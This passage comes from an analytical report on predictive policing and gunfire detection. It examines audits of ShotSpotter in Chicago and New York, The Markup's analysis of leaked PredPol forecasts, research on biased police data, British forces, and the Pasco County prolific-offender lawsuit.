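If officers find evidence at half of real shootings, an evidence rate of 10.9 percent means that about 22 percent of alerts were gunfire. If they find it at only one in eight, the figure is about 87 percent. The Chicago data fit both estimates because, of the alerts with an outcome, officers closed 70 percent under a catch-all code for "other police service" and marked only 585, or 1.4 percent, as not genuine. The formula also assumes that the evidence comes from the shots that set off the alert. Some of the 4,556 cases were for illegal possession, and finding someone with a gun does not prove that anyone fired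 it.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General also examined police stops linked to alerts. Officers had linked 1,056 alerts to at least one stop, involving 1,740 people. They patted someone down after 825 of those alerts and recovered a gun after 152. In one case, police stopped a man who walked out from beside a building where the system had reported a single shot. They found an open can of alcohol and a small amount of crack cocaine, and arrested him for the drugs.

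Alerts also affected other stops. The auditors searched for reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match any alert, found 1,366, and read a sample of 72. In ten of these, officers who were not responding to an alert cited the number of past alerts in the area as part of their reason for stopping someone or patting them down. In one report, a man had raised his middle finger at passing officers, who noticed something heavy in the pocket of his hooded top. They wrote that the many alerts nearby, along with local gang activity, led them to believe it could be a gun. They found no weapon. Only one of the ten stops led to an arrest.

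The auditors concluded that frequent alerts may be changing how officers treat people in an area. The evidence is suggestive but limited. The sample included only reports that mentioned ShotSpotter, so it can't show how common the practice was, and before they had the alerts, the same officers might have written "high-crime area" instead. Still, officers in these reports used unverified alerts as grounds for suspecting a particular person. Chicago had installed sensors in only some districts, so a street's reputation for alerts depended partly on where the sensors were. Any drugs or guns that officers found in these stops would enter the records as discovered incidents, the kind that drives a runaway feedback loop.

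### New York's contract and the vendor's reply

New York's comptroller, the city's elected financial officer, approached ShotSpotter as a purchase. New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in June 2024, covers a contract on which the police had spent more than $45 million. The company had to reach 90 percent on this measure or give up part of its fee:

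performance = alerts ÷ (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed as noise)

False alarms raise this score, because every alert counts as correct. In July 2022 the company sent 95 alerts in Manhattan, missed 7 shootings and wrongly dismissed 11, for a score of 84 percent. If it had sent another 67 alerts for fireworks, it would have scored 162 out of 180, or 90 percent, and reached its target. The auditors did not accuse the company of doing this, but in a February 2025 statement, *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, the New York City Comptroller's office described the contract as an incentive to over-report.

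The measure also undercounts misses, because the police learn of a missed shooting only from a 911 call or a patrol. The company itself cites a police estimate that 75 to 80 percent of shootings in New York go unreported. If police hear about only one in four of the shootings the system misses, the 18 known misses in Manhattan that July would mean 72 actual misses, and the score would be 57 percent even if every alert was correct.

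The auditors compared alerts with what officers found at the scene. Of 940 alerts in June 2023, police confirmed 122 as shootings (13 percent) and judged 47 unfounded (5 percent), for example because the noise was firecrackers. They could not determine whether the other 771 (82 percent) were shootings. In the eight months the auditors sampled, police confirmed 8 to 20 percent of alerts as shootings.

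SoundThinking (2024), the renamed maker of ShotSpotter, responded in a letter that "the absence of evidence of a shooting isn't evidence of absence". Revolvers don't eject their cartridge cases, cases from shots fired inside a car may stay in the car, and some shooters pick up their cases because police can trace them. Witnesses may refuse to talk. Most alerts come in the evening or early morning, when officers have little access to private security cameras. The company attached recordings of what it called obvious gunfire that police had never confirmed. It chose the recordings itself, so they show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

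The company is right on the central point. If the police classifications are accurate, anywhere from 13 to 95 percent of the alerts in June 2023 could have been real gunfire. Some of the public discussion ignored this. According to FOX 5 NY's *Most alerts from the NYPD's gunfire detection system are unconfirmed shootings*, the comptroller, Brad Lander, said officers had spent thousands of hours on "unfounded reports of gunfire". Lander's auditors had estimated that officers spent 15.7 hours on unfounded alerts that June. The other 411 hours in their estimate were spent on alerts that nobody could classify, and some of that time went to searching for evidence of real shootings.

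But if an empty scene can't show that an alert was wrong, an alert can't show that there was gunfire, which undermines the company's own figures. SoundThinking calls the contract score an "accuracy rate", though it counts every alert as correct. Estimates of unreported gunfire can be circular in the same way. The Chicago auditors cite a Brookings Institution study in which only 12.4 percent of incidents in Washington led to a 911 call. The study used ShotSpotter data to count the incidents, so it would count any firework mistakenly classified as gunfire as an unreported shooting.

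In a later statement, SoundThinking said that the police department's response had disproved the audit's statistics. In the passages of that response that the company quoted in its letter, the police only object to using confirmed shootings as a measure and say it is difficult to work out how many alerts were real.

A city could narrow the range by checking how often officers find cartridge cases at shootings they already know to be real, such as those on video. That would give a rough value for the missing term in the formula. The value would probably be too high, since police search harder when they know someone fired a gun.

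The New York City Comptroller and the police also disagreed about how much time ShotSpotter saves. The Comptroller calculated that officers arrived 3 minutes 50 seconds after an alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about shots outdoors, a difference of 1 minute 38 seconds. In a response printed with the Comptroller's report, the police objected that this ignores the time before a witness calls. The objection is fair, but the calculation also left out the 43 seconds that ShotSpotter took on average to send an alert. The real advantage is therefore larger than 1 minute 38 seconds only if callers wait more than 43 seconds, and nobody has measured how long they wait.

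The best evidence in the system's favour, given in an appendix to the audit, is that 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023 had no matching 911 call, so police might never have learned of them without an alert. The true number of such shootings is probably higher, because a 911 call was one way to confirm a shooting. The city has to weigh this benefit against the time officers spent on the 818 alerts they did not confirm, and any effect on the people they met while responding.

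### Access to records that police chose to keep

All of these auditors had a legal right to the records, so they could check one source against another. In Los Angeles, they compared GPS records of visits with officers' logs. In Chicago, they found that outside agencies received risk scores, although senior police staff had said that none had access. An outsider with only one set of records would have missed the errors in both cities.

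Even with their access, the auditors lacked information that police had never recorded. Police in Los Angeles used a tick box to show whether someone was an active chronic offender but did not record when that person had joined or left the list. In about 80 percent of the Chicago stop reports that matched an alert, officers had entered only the last five digits of a ten-digit event number, so the auditors had to reconstruct the rest. New York's police did not track whether detectives later confirmed an alert that patrol officers had left open, but then argued that the confirmed figure was too low because it left out such cases.

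Missing records tend to make it easier for a department to continue what it is already doing. When the New York City Comptroller recommended a proper evaluation before any renewal of the contract, the police replied that there was no time, although almost six months remained. The Los Angeles auditors tried to prevent this problem in future programmes by asking the department to record why and when it listed each person, and the purpose and outcome of each contact.

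Even with better logs, auditors could not tell what would have happened without the tool. New York could have run a controlled comparison, which SoundThinking dismissed as "an unachievable feat", because the city installed its sensors in stages. The auditors identified five precincts with many shootings that, for reasons the auditors could not discover, received no sensors in the first round and got them between 2016 and 2018. If the police had drawn lots to decide which high-shooting precincts went first, they could have compared deaths, arrests and response times in the two groups, at little extra cost and while still responding to every alert.

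## Investigations by journalists and outside researchers

A Gizmodo reporter came across PredPol's unreleased forecasts in 2020. According to The Markup, the reporter searched for the company's name online and found some Los Angeles police documents in an Amazon storage folder. By changing the web addresses, the reporter reached nearly eight million forecasts that had no password protection.

The folder covered 70 customers, including one forecasting oil theft in Venezuela and another forecasting protests in Bahrain. Gizmodo and The Markup kept only US city and county agencies with at least six months of data. They checked with the agencies and in contracts and press reports to find out when each agency had used the software, and threw out forecasts from other dates. That left 5.9 million forecasts made for 38 agencies between February 2018 and January 2021.

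### Which neighbourhoods got the boxes

The reporters counted the forecasts in every census block group, an area that usually has between 600 and 3,000 residents. In each city or county they picked out the 5 percent of block groups with the most forecasts and the 5 percent with the fewest, then compared the residents with those of the whole jurisdiction. The Markup gives these results, which use the most cautious of several census estimates:

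| Group | Jurisdictions (of 38) where its share was above average in the most-forecast areas | Jurisdictions where its share was above average in the least-forecast areas |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 | 6 |
| Latino residents | 21 | 7 |
| White residents | 8 | 28 |

Households earning under $45,000 a year were over-represented in the most-forecast areas in 27 jurisdictions.

The Markup also states that "Black or Latino" residents were over-represented in those areas in 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, or 84 percent. This may be weaker evidence than it sounds. If a jurisdiction counted whenever either group was over-represented, about three quarters would qualify even if the forecasts were unrelated to race, just as two coin tosses give at least one head three times in four. The figures for white residents are much harder to explain by chance, because they were above average in only 8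 jurisdictions, when chance would produce roughly half.

Across whole jurisdictions, the relationship between forecasts and race or ethnicity was fairly weak. On a scale from −1 to 1, the median correlation between a block group's forecasts and the Black share of its residents was 0.16. The figure was 0.14 for the Latino share and −0.26 for the white share. Block groups are a coarse measure, because they averaged 28 blocks and a PredPol box is about the size of one block. The reporters therefore looked inside a small number of block groups whose populations had barely changed since the 2010 census. In 36 of the 46 that were mostly white, the forecasts concentrated on blocks with more Black or Latino residents. In one part of Northridge, Los Angeles, every forecast fell on a block where almost everyone was Latino.

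The software forecast crime at some places unusually often. In Jacksonville, Texas, it forecast assaults at one public housing complex 3,276 times in 614 days. Police made 31 arrests there over the same period, four of them for assault or domestic violence. PredPol said Jacksonville received repeat forecasts because it had set up too many shifts.

About ten jurisdictions did not follow the general pattern. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many boxes covered the car parks of shops and sports fields in wealthier, whiter areas, and the method counted these boxes toward the people living nearby.

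### The company's reply and the missing crime rate

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete" but accepted that the forecasts appeared to be genuine. He pointed out that the folder included test forecasts for at least 20 departments that had stopped using the software, but the reporters had already removed those forecasts. They offered to let him check the dates. He offered them free use of the software on public crime data if they dropped the leaked forecasts, but they declined, and he stopped answering.

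MacDonald's more important argument was that neighbourhoods got more boxes because their residents reported more crime. The neighbourhood comparison cannot refute this. If area A gets three times as many boxes as area B, the map cannot show whether A has three times as much crime or the two have equal crime and A's is three times as likely to be recorded.

The Markup argued that the records were skewed because white and better-off victims are less likely to call the police. The journalist Jesse Singal objected in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims* that this gap is far too small to explain the disparities. He cites federal surveys in which 54 percent of Black victims of violent crime and 46 percent of white victims had reported it. In 2008, Black people were about 2.2 times as likely as white people to be victims of a completed violent crime. Together,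 these figures imply that reported victimisation was about 2.6 times as high for Black people (2.2 × 54/46). Uneven reporting would have exaggerated a real difference, but most of the difference would remain if both groups reported crime at the same rate.

Singal is right that a disparity in forecasts is weak evidence of bias unless it is compared with a disparity in crime. But the national figures can't establish whether the forecasts were biased in any of the 38 jurisdictions. They cover violent crime, while many of the forecasts were for burglary and car crime, and they describe victims rather than the places where crimes happened. They also leave out incidents that officers discovered. Police and other experts told The Markup that the crime feeds included incidents reported by officers as well as by the public.

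Singal also complained that the reporters had not tested the forecasts' accuracy and had not said why they couldn't. But they had explained in their published methodology that they couldn't because they didn't know which boxes police had visited. An accuracy test would not have answered the question about bias anyway, because it would have scored the forecasts against the department's own crime reports.

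Singal also objects to the word "targeted" because it implies that patrols are a burden. In a 2020 Gallup poll, 81 percent of Black respondents and 83 percent of Hispanic respondents wanted police to spend at least as much time in their area as they already did. The number of boxes alone therefore can't measure harm. The poll doesn't show that residents welcomed the extra boxes, though, because people may want patrols and still object to how officers treat them.

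PredPol's founders had found a similar disparity. In a 2018 study of Indianapolis, they estimated that Latino residents would have received two to four times as much patrol as white residents under the algorithm. They devised a version that distributed patrols more evenly, but it was less accurate when scored against later crime reports. MacDonald said the company had not adopted it because it would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. The company had also not sent the study to its police customers, saying it was academic work done independently of PredPol.

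The leaked forecasts showed that four of the 38 agencies had used PredPol's software to predict drug crime, the use that Lum and Isaac had simulated for Oakland. PredPol had responded to the simulation by saying that it did not use drug offences. One of the four agencies, in Piscataway, New Jersey, had nearly 9,600 drug forecasts. MacDonald said the company advised against this use but left the choice to its customers. Piscataway's police chief didn't recall any such advice.

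### Forecasts and arrests

The reporters sent more than 100 public records requests to 43 agencies to find out what police did with the forecasts. Most refused to provide any data. Eleven released records of arrests (about 270,000 in total), eight of stops, and five of officers using force.

In all eleven departments, the areas with the most forecasts had more arrests per resident than the jurisdiction as a whole. But arrest rates in those areas were about the same whether or not the software had forecast a crime that day. The reporters compared weekly arrests with weekly forecasts in ten of the departments and found no strong correlation in any of them. Most likely, the software mainly pointed to places where police were already making arrests, and a new forecast changed little.

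That is weak evidence that the software was harmless, because officers may have ignored it. In Plainfield, patrols visited about one forecast in 180. If a visit doubled the chance of an arrest, arrests across all the forecast boxes would rise by about half a percent, which is too small to show up in a correlation of this kind. The same data can't support PredPol's claim that patrols in its boxes reduce arrests by deterring crime.

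Individual arrests are just as hard to trace to a forecast. In Elgin, Illinois, an officer arrested a man for trespassing at a low-income housing complex where his partner lived with their three children. She says the arrest led to an eviction notice. PredPol had forecast crime at the complex for the time of the arrest, but the deputy chief said other police programmes had brought officers there. Defence lawyers, like the reporters, can rarely establish whether a forecast led to an arrest. Their national association said nobody tells its members when crime prediction software has led to a charge, and the prosecutors' association said the members it asked had never heard of such a case.

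### Testing the forecasts in Plainfield

Testing PredPol's accuracy requires dosage records, which log police visits to the predicted locations. Nearly every agency refused to release them, and many said they had cancelled PredPol and could no longer log in. Portage, Michigan, released two days' worth. Only Plainfield, a city of about 54,000 people, supplied enough to use. The reporters at first set Plainfield's records aside because they showed so few visits that they looked incomplete.

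Late in the reporting, Plainfield officials said that the department had paid for the software but rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols, and that the few recorded visits were coincidences. This made Plainfield a good place to test the forecasts, because patrols had hardly affected the outcomes. The officials' account conflicts with a testimonial on the company's website, in which a Plainfield sergeant described training more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. A police captain told the reporters he didn't know how the sergeant, since retired, had come to that conclusion.

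The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* appeared in 2023, shortly before the software's maker, by then called Geolitica, closed. It covers the 297 days from 25 February to 18 December 2018. The software made 80 forecasts a day, or 23,760 in total. The reporters removed the 129 whose locations a patrol had visited, leaving 23,631.

A forecast counted as correct if someone reported a crime of the predicted type inside the box during the forecast's shift, which lasted 11 hours and 15 minutes. The reporters enlarged the boxes from about 500 feet a side to 600 to allow for imprecise addresses, which made matches more likely. Even so, fewer than 100 forecasts matched. The hit rate was 0.6 percent for robbery and aggravated assault, which the software treated as one category, and 0.1 percent for burglary.

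The Markup concluded that the software was "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map". It did not calculate how well the darts would do, but a rough estimate is possible:

1. Plainfield covers about 6 square miles, or 167 million square feet. A 600-foot box covers 360,000 square feet, so the city holds about 465 of them.
2. Dividing the 297 days into 12-hour windows gives 594 windows, and 465 × 594 is about 276,000 combinations of box and window.
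3. Police recorded 139 robberies and aggravated assaults. If each falls in a different combination, a box placed at random has a chance of 139/276,000, or 0.05 percent, of containing one. For the 116 burglaries, the chance is 0.04 percent.

| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Crimes reported | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes that matched a forecast | 20 | 8 |
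| Hit rate | 0.56% | about 0.1% |
| Hit rate of random boxes | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| Software compared with chance | about 11 times better | about 2 times better |

For robbery and assault, the software scored 32 matches, while random boxes would have scored about three. Several of the 32 were overlapping forecasts of the same crime, but even counting each crime once, the software did about seven times as well as chance. The developers' own figures from the Los Angeles trial imply that it did nearly five times as well as chance there, so the Plainfield forecasts were not unusually bad. The burglary result is much less convincing. The software matched eight burglaries and random boxes would have matched about four, a gap that luck would produce about one time in fifteen.

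The estimate assumes that random boxes could fall anywhere in the city, including any parks and railway land. If a fifth of Plainfield were empty, random boxes confined to the rest would hit more often, and the software's advantage for robbery and assault would fall from about eleven times to nine. Unreported crime lowers the measured hit rates of both the software and random boxes, so the ratio between them stays the same unless crimes inside the software's boxes are more or less likely to be reported than crimes elsewhere. The Markup published its data and code, so anyone can replace the estimate with an exact calculation.

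Beating chance is also a low bar, because crime clusters and police know roughly where. A better comparison would be a map of the previous year's robberies. The criminologist Andrew Wheeler made this kind of comparison in Dallas for risk terrain modelling, a rival method that predicts crime from features such as bars and subway entrances. He reports in *Youtube interview with Manny San Pedro on Crime Analysis and Data Science* that assuming crime would recur where it had happened before gave much better predictions. Nobody has published such a comparison for Plainfield.

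Whatever the benchmark, the forecasts were of little use to an officer. About one robbery or assault forecast in 180 came true at some point during a shift of more than eleven hours. An officer who spent twenty minutes in a box at a random time would have been there during the crime about once in 6,000 visits. A patrol can deter crime without such exact timing, and some research suggests that its effect lasts about two hours. If so, roughly one visit in 900 would have had a chance of preventing a robbery or assault.

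Much of the problem was the number of forecasts. With 139 crimes and 5,722 forecasts, even software that anticipated every crime once would have had a hit rate of only 2.4 percent. Over the ten months, the boxes appeared at about 360 locations, enough to cover about half the city if none overlapped. Plainfield wasn't an extreme case, since the median for the other 37 jurisdictions was 107 forecasts a day. Elgin's police chief wrote in a 2019 thesis that the company had warned her department that the software might not be very effective in places with little crime.

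The results from one suburb can't be applied to Los Angeles, where crime is denser and a box is more likely to contain a crime. But Plainfield could have run the same test before it paid $20,500 for the first year, because the department already had the crime reports and the test required no patrols. Wheeler advises buyers to give a vendor one year of their data, ask for forecasts of the next year, and do the scoring themselves.

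### Records made by police under investigation

The journalists had forecasts but knew little about how police had produced the underlying records. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) examined how police produced such records, without using any forecasts. It relied entirely on public documents, chiefly federal investigations and court-supervised settlements that had found corrupt, racially biased or illegal policing. It identified thirteen US jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive software while such policing was going on. In nine of them, records from that period were available to the software. The documents didn't show whether this was also true of the other four.

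Richardson and colleagues found that bad records were available to the software in nine of the thirteen jurisdictions, but they acknowledge that secrecy about the systems often made it impossible to confirm that the software used those records. They also chose the jurisdictions for their documented misconduct, so the figure can't be used to estimate how common the problem is among police departments in general.

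The study's main contribution is to show how police misconduct can distort data that looks neutral. In New York, retired senior officers described pressure to make crime appear to fall. Some commanders went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints, which kept those incidents out of the records. Officers elsewhere planted drugs on innocent people to meet arrest quotas, which added crimes that never happened. PredPol said it excluded arrests from its data, but that would address only the second problem.

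Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, and the error became known only in 2015, after the department had started using PredPol. Richardson and colleagues found no evidence on whether the software used these records. The misclassified records probably made little difference to the forecasts of burglary and car theft, but they would matter a great deal to a forecast of violent crime.

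Brantingham, PredPol's co-founder, has argued that researchers should learn to detect and correct biases in police data rather than reject the data outright. Richardson and colleagues doubt that this is possible when the process that produces the data is itself suspect. Whether correction is possible depends on the kind of bias. A department that knows where its officers went can correct for uneven patrols, as Ensign and colleagues showed, but no formula can identify which arrests were based on planted drugs. Court settlements don't solve this either, because they change officers' future conduct but usually leave the old records in place for the software to use.

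Chicago is the study's strongest case. Federal investigators who reviewed police records from 2011 to 2016 found a pattern of unconstitutional force and false reports by officers, some of which had led to wrongful arrests and convictions. The city built its Strategic Subject List during the same years, and several of the variables counted arrests, so the link between the records and the model is direct. The list scored 56 percent of Black men under 30 in the city. The study doesn't measure how many scores would have changed without the unlawful arrests.

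The Chicago case also shows how outsiders can draw wrong conclusions from partial data. Richardson and colleagues disputed reports that everyone on the list had been arrested and fingerprinted, citing a finding by Upturn and The New York Times that more than a third had never been arrested or been a victim of crime. But Chicago's inspector general, who had access to the department's systems, found a year later that only people with a recent arrest received a score. The public file counted arrests only for certain offences, such as violence, weapons and drugs, so the outside analysts had probably taken zeros in the file to mean that a person had never been arrested.

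Federal investigators had documented unlawful stops, searches and arrests in New Orleans. Richardson and colleagues considered it extremely likely that predictive software had used some of the resulting data, but the city had disclosed too little for them to confirm it. In Maricopa County, Arizona, they could establish only a high risk of this. When an agency refuses to say what data its software uses, outsiders can only argue from its reputation or sue for the records.

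### British police forces

British researchers have sometimes had better access, but under conditions. London's Metropolitan Police began trying out predictive tools in 2013. By late 2014 it was running three commercial products in two boroughs each, and a model built by its own analysts in most of the others. It let a team from Canterbury Christ Church University evaluate them. *Evaluation of the MPS Predictive Policing Trial* (Bryant, Azhar and colleagues, 2015) scored the forecasts against crime data from two towns outside London, Reading and Slough. The Markup could run that kind of test in only one American city. But the vendors had supplied their products free under non-disclosure agreements, so the university blacked out any passage that might identify them, and other police forces could not have used the published version to decide which product to buy.

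Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025) covers many more forces in less technical depth. Through freedom of information requests, Amnesty found that at least 33 UK forces had used some kind of crime prediction. Of these, 32 had used place-based tools and 11 had used tools that assess individuals. Amnesty argued that the tools direct police toward poor and minority communities that are already over-policed, and called for a ban. The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that the public would expect forces to concentrate on the areas with the most reported crime, and defended hot-spot patrols as an effective deterrent.

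Amnesty and the police were having much the same argument as The Markup and PredPol. Amnesty's count of forces is good evidence of how widely British police have adopted these tools, but it can't show whether any particular forecast exaggerates the crime in a neighbourhood. The police reply relies on reported crime, which the forecasts are also based on. To find out whether its forecasts exaggerate crime, a force would have to compare them with a local survey of victims, as Akpinar and colleagues did for simulated forecasts in Bogotá.

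## Court cases over forecasting and surveillance tools

Lawsuits can uncover evidence that audits and records requests often miss, such as what officers wrote to one another about a programme's purpose. They can also make a promise to stop legally binding. But a claimant first needs *standing*, the legal right to bring a case, which in US federal courts usually requires a concrete injury. People on a police list can sometimes show one because officers come to their door, but people who live in an area flagged by a forecast rarely can, because they don't know whether a patrol came because of it.

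### The prolific offender list in Pasco County

Pasco County, Florida, ran a programme that scored individuals under its sheriff, Chris Nocco. The Tampa Bay Times exposed it in September 2020, and four residents sued in federal court in March 2021. Dalanea Taylor had been on the programme's list, and Tammy Heilman, Darlene Deegan and Robert Jones had sons on it. The Institute for Justice, a nonprofit law firm, represented them.

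The Institute for Justice's *Plaintiffs' Complaint for Damages, Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2021) draws on the sheriff's own manual to describe how people got onto the list. Staff added up points by hand. A person received points for arrests, even without a conviction, and for crimes they were suspected of but never charged with. They could get more for "other involvement" in an offence, such as being a witness, the victim or the person who reported it. Frequent offending counted for more than the number of charges, so several petty offences in a short time could outrank a few serious ones. The office also aimed for a set number of names, so if the county had fewer serious offenders, people with minor records would fill the remaining places. Nobody on the list had received notice or a hearing, and there was no procedure for getting off it.

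Under the manual, deputies had to visit each listed person regularly, at least once a quarter according to the plaintiffs and at least once a month according to the sheriff. They were to tell the person to either stop committing crimes or face "relentless pursuit, arrest, and prosecution". A zero-tolerance policy removed deputies' discretion to let a listed person off, and the plaintiffs alleged that it extended to relatives.

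Taylor had gone to prison at 15 for property crimes, including car thefts. She said deputies began visiting within a week of her release in March 2017 and sometimes came every other day. Deputies cited the three parents for things like long grass and missing house numbers. Deegan's fines totaled $3,000, and Heilman's included $2,500 for keeping chickens. Jones said he never received notice of his citations, missed the hearings and was arrested for failing to appear. Deputies arrested him five times in seven months without a conviction, and he moved his family out of the county.

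The sheriff's office defended the programme as a way to reduce crime and help people. In a letter to the newspaper before its investigation appeared, the Pasco Sheriff’s Office (2020) wrote that deputies handed out information about support services during their visits. In court, the Pasco Sheriff’s Office's *Defendant Sheriff Nocco’s Second Amended Motion for Summary Judgment on All Claims* (2023) accused the plaintiffs of picking a handful of bad encounters from hundreds. It also gave a different account of several incidents:

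| Incident | Plaintiffs' account | Sheriff's account |
|---|---|---|
| Heilman's arrest, September 2016 | She refused to discuss her son without a lawyer and drove off, and deputies stopped her over seat belts | A deputy came to arrest her for lying in a burglary investigation, and she tried to evade him |
| Heilman's arrest, September 2018 | She opened her screen door into a deputy while agreeing to a search | Deputies had a court order to pick up one of her children, and she deliberately swung the door into one of them |
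| Deputies climb Deegan's fence | Deputies were harassing her over her son's whereabouts | Deputies had probable cause to arrest her son for stealing a kayak |

The dispatch record listed the fence incident as a "prolific offender check". The sheriff's lawyers argued that someone's choice from a drop-down menu did not outweigh the video and the written reports. They may be right, but any count of visits based on the dispatch data would have included this one.

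### What the internal documents added

The plaintiffs used discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, to obtain emails, staff records and hundreds of hours of body-camera video. In *Case Closed*, a statement for the Institute for Justice, Wilson (2024) quotes an email in which a deputy said the aim was to get people "to move away or go to prison". A colleague who handled code citations wrote in his performance review that his most significant achievement was helping to get people evicted from thirteen addresses, and his supervisor praised him. In one video, a deputy tells a plaintiff that she is getting citations because her son is on the list.

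The plaintiffs' lawyers chose these examples, so they don't show what a typical visit was like. The sheriff's lawyers said the videos mostly show deputies walking to the front door, knocking and talking to whoever answered. The judge noted that some deputies apologised for the visits and that the plaintiffs sometimes seemed at ease. But the performance review is strong evidence regardless of what a typical visit was like, because it shows a supervisor rewarding evictions. The auditors in Los Angeles often couldn't tell whether officers had acted because of a person's place on the list, whereas some Pasco deputies had said in writing or on camera that this was why they acted.

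### What the plaintiffs had to prove

Under *Monell*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision, a person who sues a local agency for violating their rights must prove that the agency's official policy, or a custom so widespread that it amounts to policy, caused the violation. The sheriff's lawyers argued that there was no written rule on how deputies should behave during a visit. They also argued that earlier visits could prove a custom only if they had been unconstitutional in a similar way, so twelve annoying visits could not show that a custom caused an unconstitutional thirteenth. They wrote that the visits were "all over the map" in length, intensity and demeanour.

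This argument allows poor control of a programme to serve as a defence. The Los Angeles auditors criticised the department because its areas ran the same list in different ways, but in a *Monell* case that inconsistency makes a custom harder to prove.

Judge Steven Merryday gave each side part of what it wanted in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2024). He found that the written policies did not violate the Constitution on their face. Whether the sheriff's office had violated these plaintiffs' rights in practice was a question for trial. That left three claims:

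- *Fourth Amendment (searches and seizures).* Police may knock on a door without suspecting anyone, as any visitor may. The trial would have examined whether the frequency, timing and manner of the visits went beyond that.
- *First Amendment (family life).* The three parents could argue that the sheriff's office had directly and substantially interfered with their relationships with their children.
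- *Procedural due process.* The plaintiffs could argue that they should have received formal notice and a hearing.

The plaintiffs lost several other claims. Merryday had dismissed their equal protection claim in March 2022. He now rejected the argument that the programme was so arbitrary that no procedure could justify it, noting that the plaintiffs bore some responsibility for each citation. He also ruled against Taylor's First Amendment claim, which concerned a family friend she had lived with. Heilman could not seek damages over her two arrests because she had pleaded guilty to charges from both, and a plaintiff can't use a civil suit to undermine a conviction that still stands.

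Secrecy also affected the time limit for suing. All the incidents involving Jones were more than four years old when he sued, which would normally be too late. Jones swore that he had not known about the programme until 2020, and Merryday left the question of when Jones should have known about it for trial.

### Harm from the score and harm from the orders

Some of the harm came from the scoring, which counted involvement in a crime even as a victim or witness. This could put people who posed little danger on the list, and its fixed number of places always had to be filled. People also had no way to correct a mistake. More careful scoring would have reduced these harms.

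It would not have prevented most of what the four plaintiffs described. Three of them had no score. Even a perfect forecast that Jones's son would reoffend would not have justified deputies citing Jones for long grass because he refused to let them in. The visits also did not follow the list closely. The sheriff's lawyers said Taylor's designation ended in 2019, but she said the visits continued until September 2020. Deegan said visits to her home began in 2016, but the sheriff's office said her son was not listed until 2017.

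The orders explain these events better. Heilman, Deegan and Jones each asked deputies to stop, and by their accounts the deputies replied that the programme required the visits. A deputy told Heilman that the instruction "from the top down" was to enforce every violation. In fairness to the sheriff, the manual did not tell deputies to behave badly once they arrived. But ordering them to keep visiting, forbidding leniency and praising evictions would predictably produce harassment even if staff had chosen the names by hand.

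Later changes at the office support this reading, because removing the algorithm did not by itself determine what deputies could do at someone's door. In January 2023, the office replaced "prolific offenders" with "focused offenders", whom staff choose without a points system. The new rules ended random checks but still allow deputies to visit the people chosen.

### The Pasco settlement

The two sides settled in December 2024, just before trial and three years and nine months after the complaint. The *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) records that visits to the plaintiffs' homes exceeded the implied permission to knock, "directly and substantially interfered" with their family relationships, and interfered with their liberty interests. The four plaintiffs shared $105,000 and had to pay their own legal fees. They had not sought damages for distress, which limited what they could have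 won at trial.

The Institute for Justice announced that the sheriff had admitted three constitutional violations, but the text also states that the sheriff denies liability. The Fourth Amendment concession is close to a full admission, since visits that go beyond the permission to knock need some other legal justification. The First Amendment wording matches the legal test the judge had set, but the sheriff could still have argued that the interference was necessary. On due process, the sheriff conceded only that the visits affected the plaintiffs' liberty, not that the plaintiffs should have received a hearing.

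In a statement published in FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*, the sheriff's office called the settlement "strictly a financial decision" and wrote that a trial could have cost millions. It correctly noted that a court had found its written policies constitutional, but the same court had left open whether the office applied them constitutionally. Because the case settled, no court answered that question, and the settlement sets no precedent for other counties.

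The visits had nearly stopped long before the settlement. The office made 229 prolific offender checks in 2021 and two in 2022. Its lawyers attributed the decline to staff shortages and a new focus on fentanyl. The plaintiffs noted that the sharpest fall came after they sued, but Merryday warned against inferring a cause from the timing. The newspaper investigation appeared six months before the lawsuit, so their effects are hard to separate.

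The settlement mattered mainly because it made reviving the programme risky. The sheriff had argued that a court order was unnecessary because the programme was over, but Merryday observed that a sheriff can easily reverse a policy that only the sheriff's office has withdrawn. The agreement, which the court can enforce, bars the office from returning to a "substantially similar" process of naming prolific offenders and repeatedly visiting them without suspicion.

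However, the agreement requires no reports and appoints no monitor, so enforcement depends on someone noticing a breach. It does not mention the focused offender programme, so a dispute over whether that programme had become "substantially similar" would depend on how often deputies visited and why. A family that deputies began visiting next year would not be a party to the agreement and might have to start a new lawsuit.

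### The fight for New York's records

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, sued the New York City Police Department (NYPD) under the state's Freedom of Information Law, which gives the public a right to government records unless the agency proves that an exemption applies. The Brennan Center did not claim that a forecast had harmed anyone.

In June 2016, the Brennan Center asked the New York Police Department for its correspondence with vendors, its policies and audits, and records of the data, algorithms and forecasts it used. The department refused the entire request two weeks later and rejected an appeal in August. The Brennan Center sued that December. It had suspected that the police were using Palantir software, because the city had paid the company more than $2.5 million. The department did not disclose until its reply to the lawsuit that it had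 built its own forecasting system after testing three commercial products.

The department made a trade-secret argument about the vendors and a security argument about its own system. Jaffe (2017) rejected most of both arguments in *Decision and Judgment*.

The police argued that vendors had expected their trial results to stay confidential, that small differences between products mattered in a highly competitive market, and that disclosure would discourage companies from offering their products. Judge Barbara Jaffe replied that a non-disclosure agreement doesn't prove that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. She found that the police official who made the argument had given no facts about how secret or valuable the information was, and that the claim about discouraging vendors was speculation.

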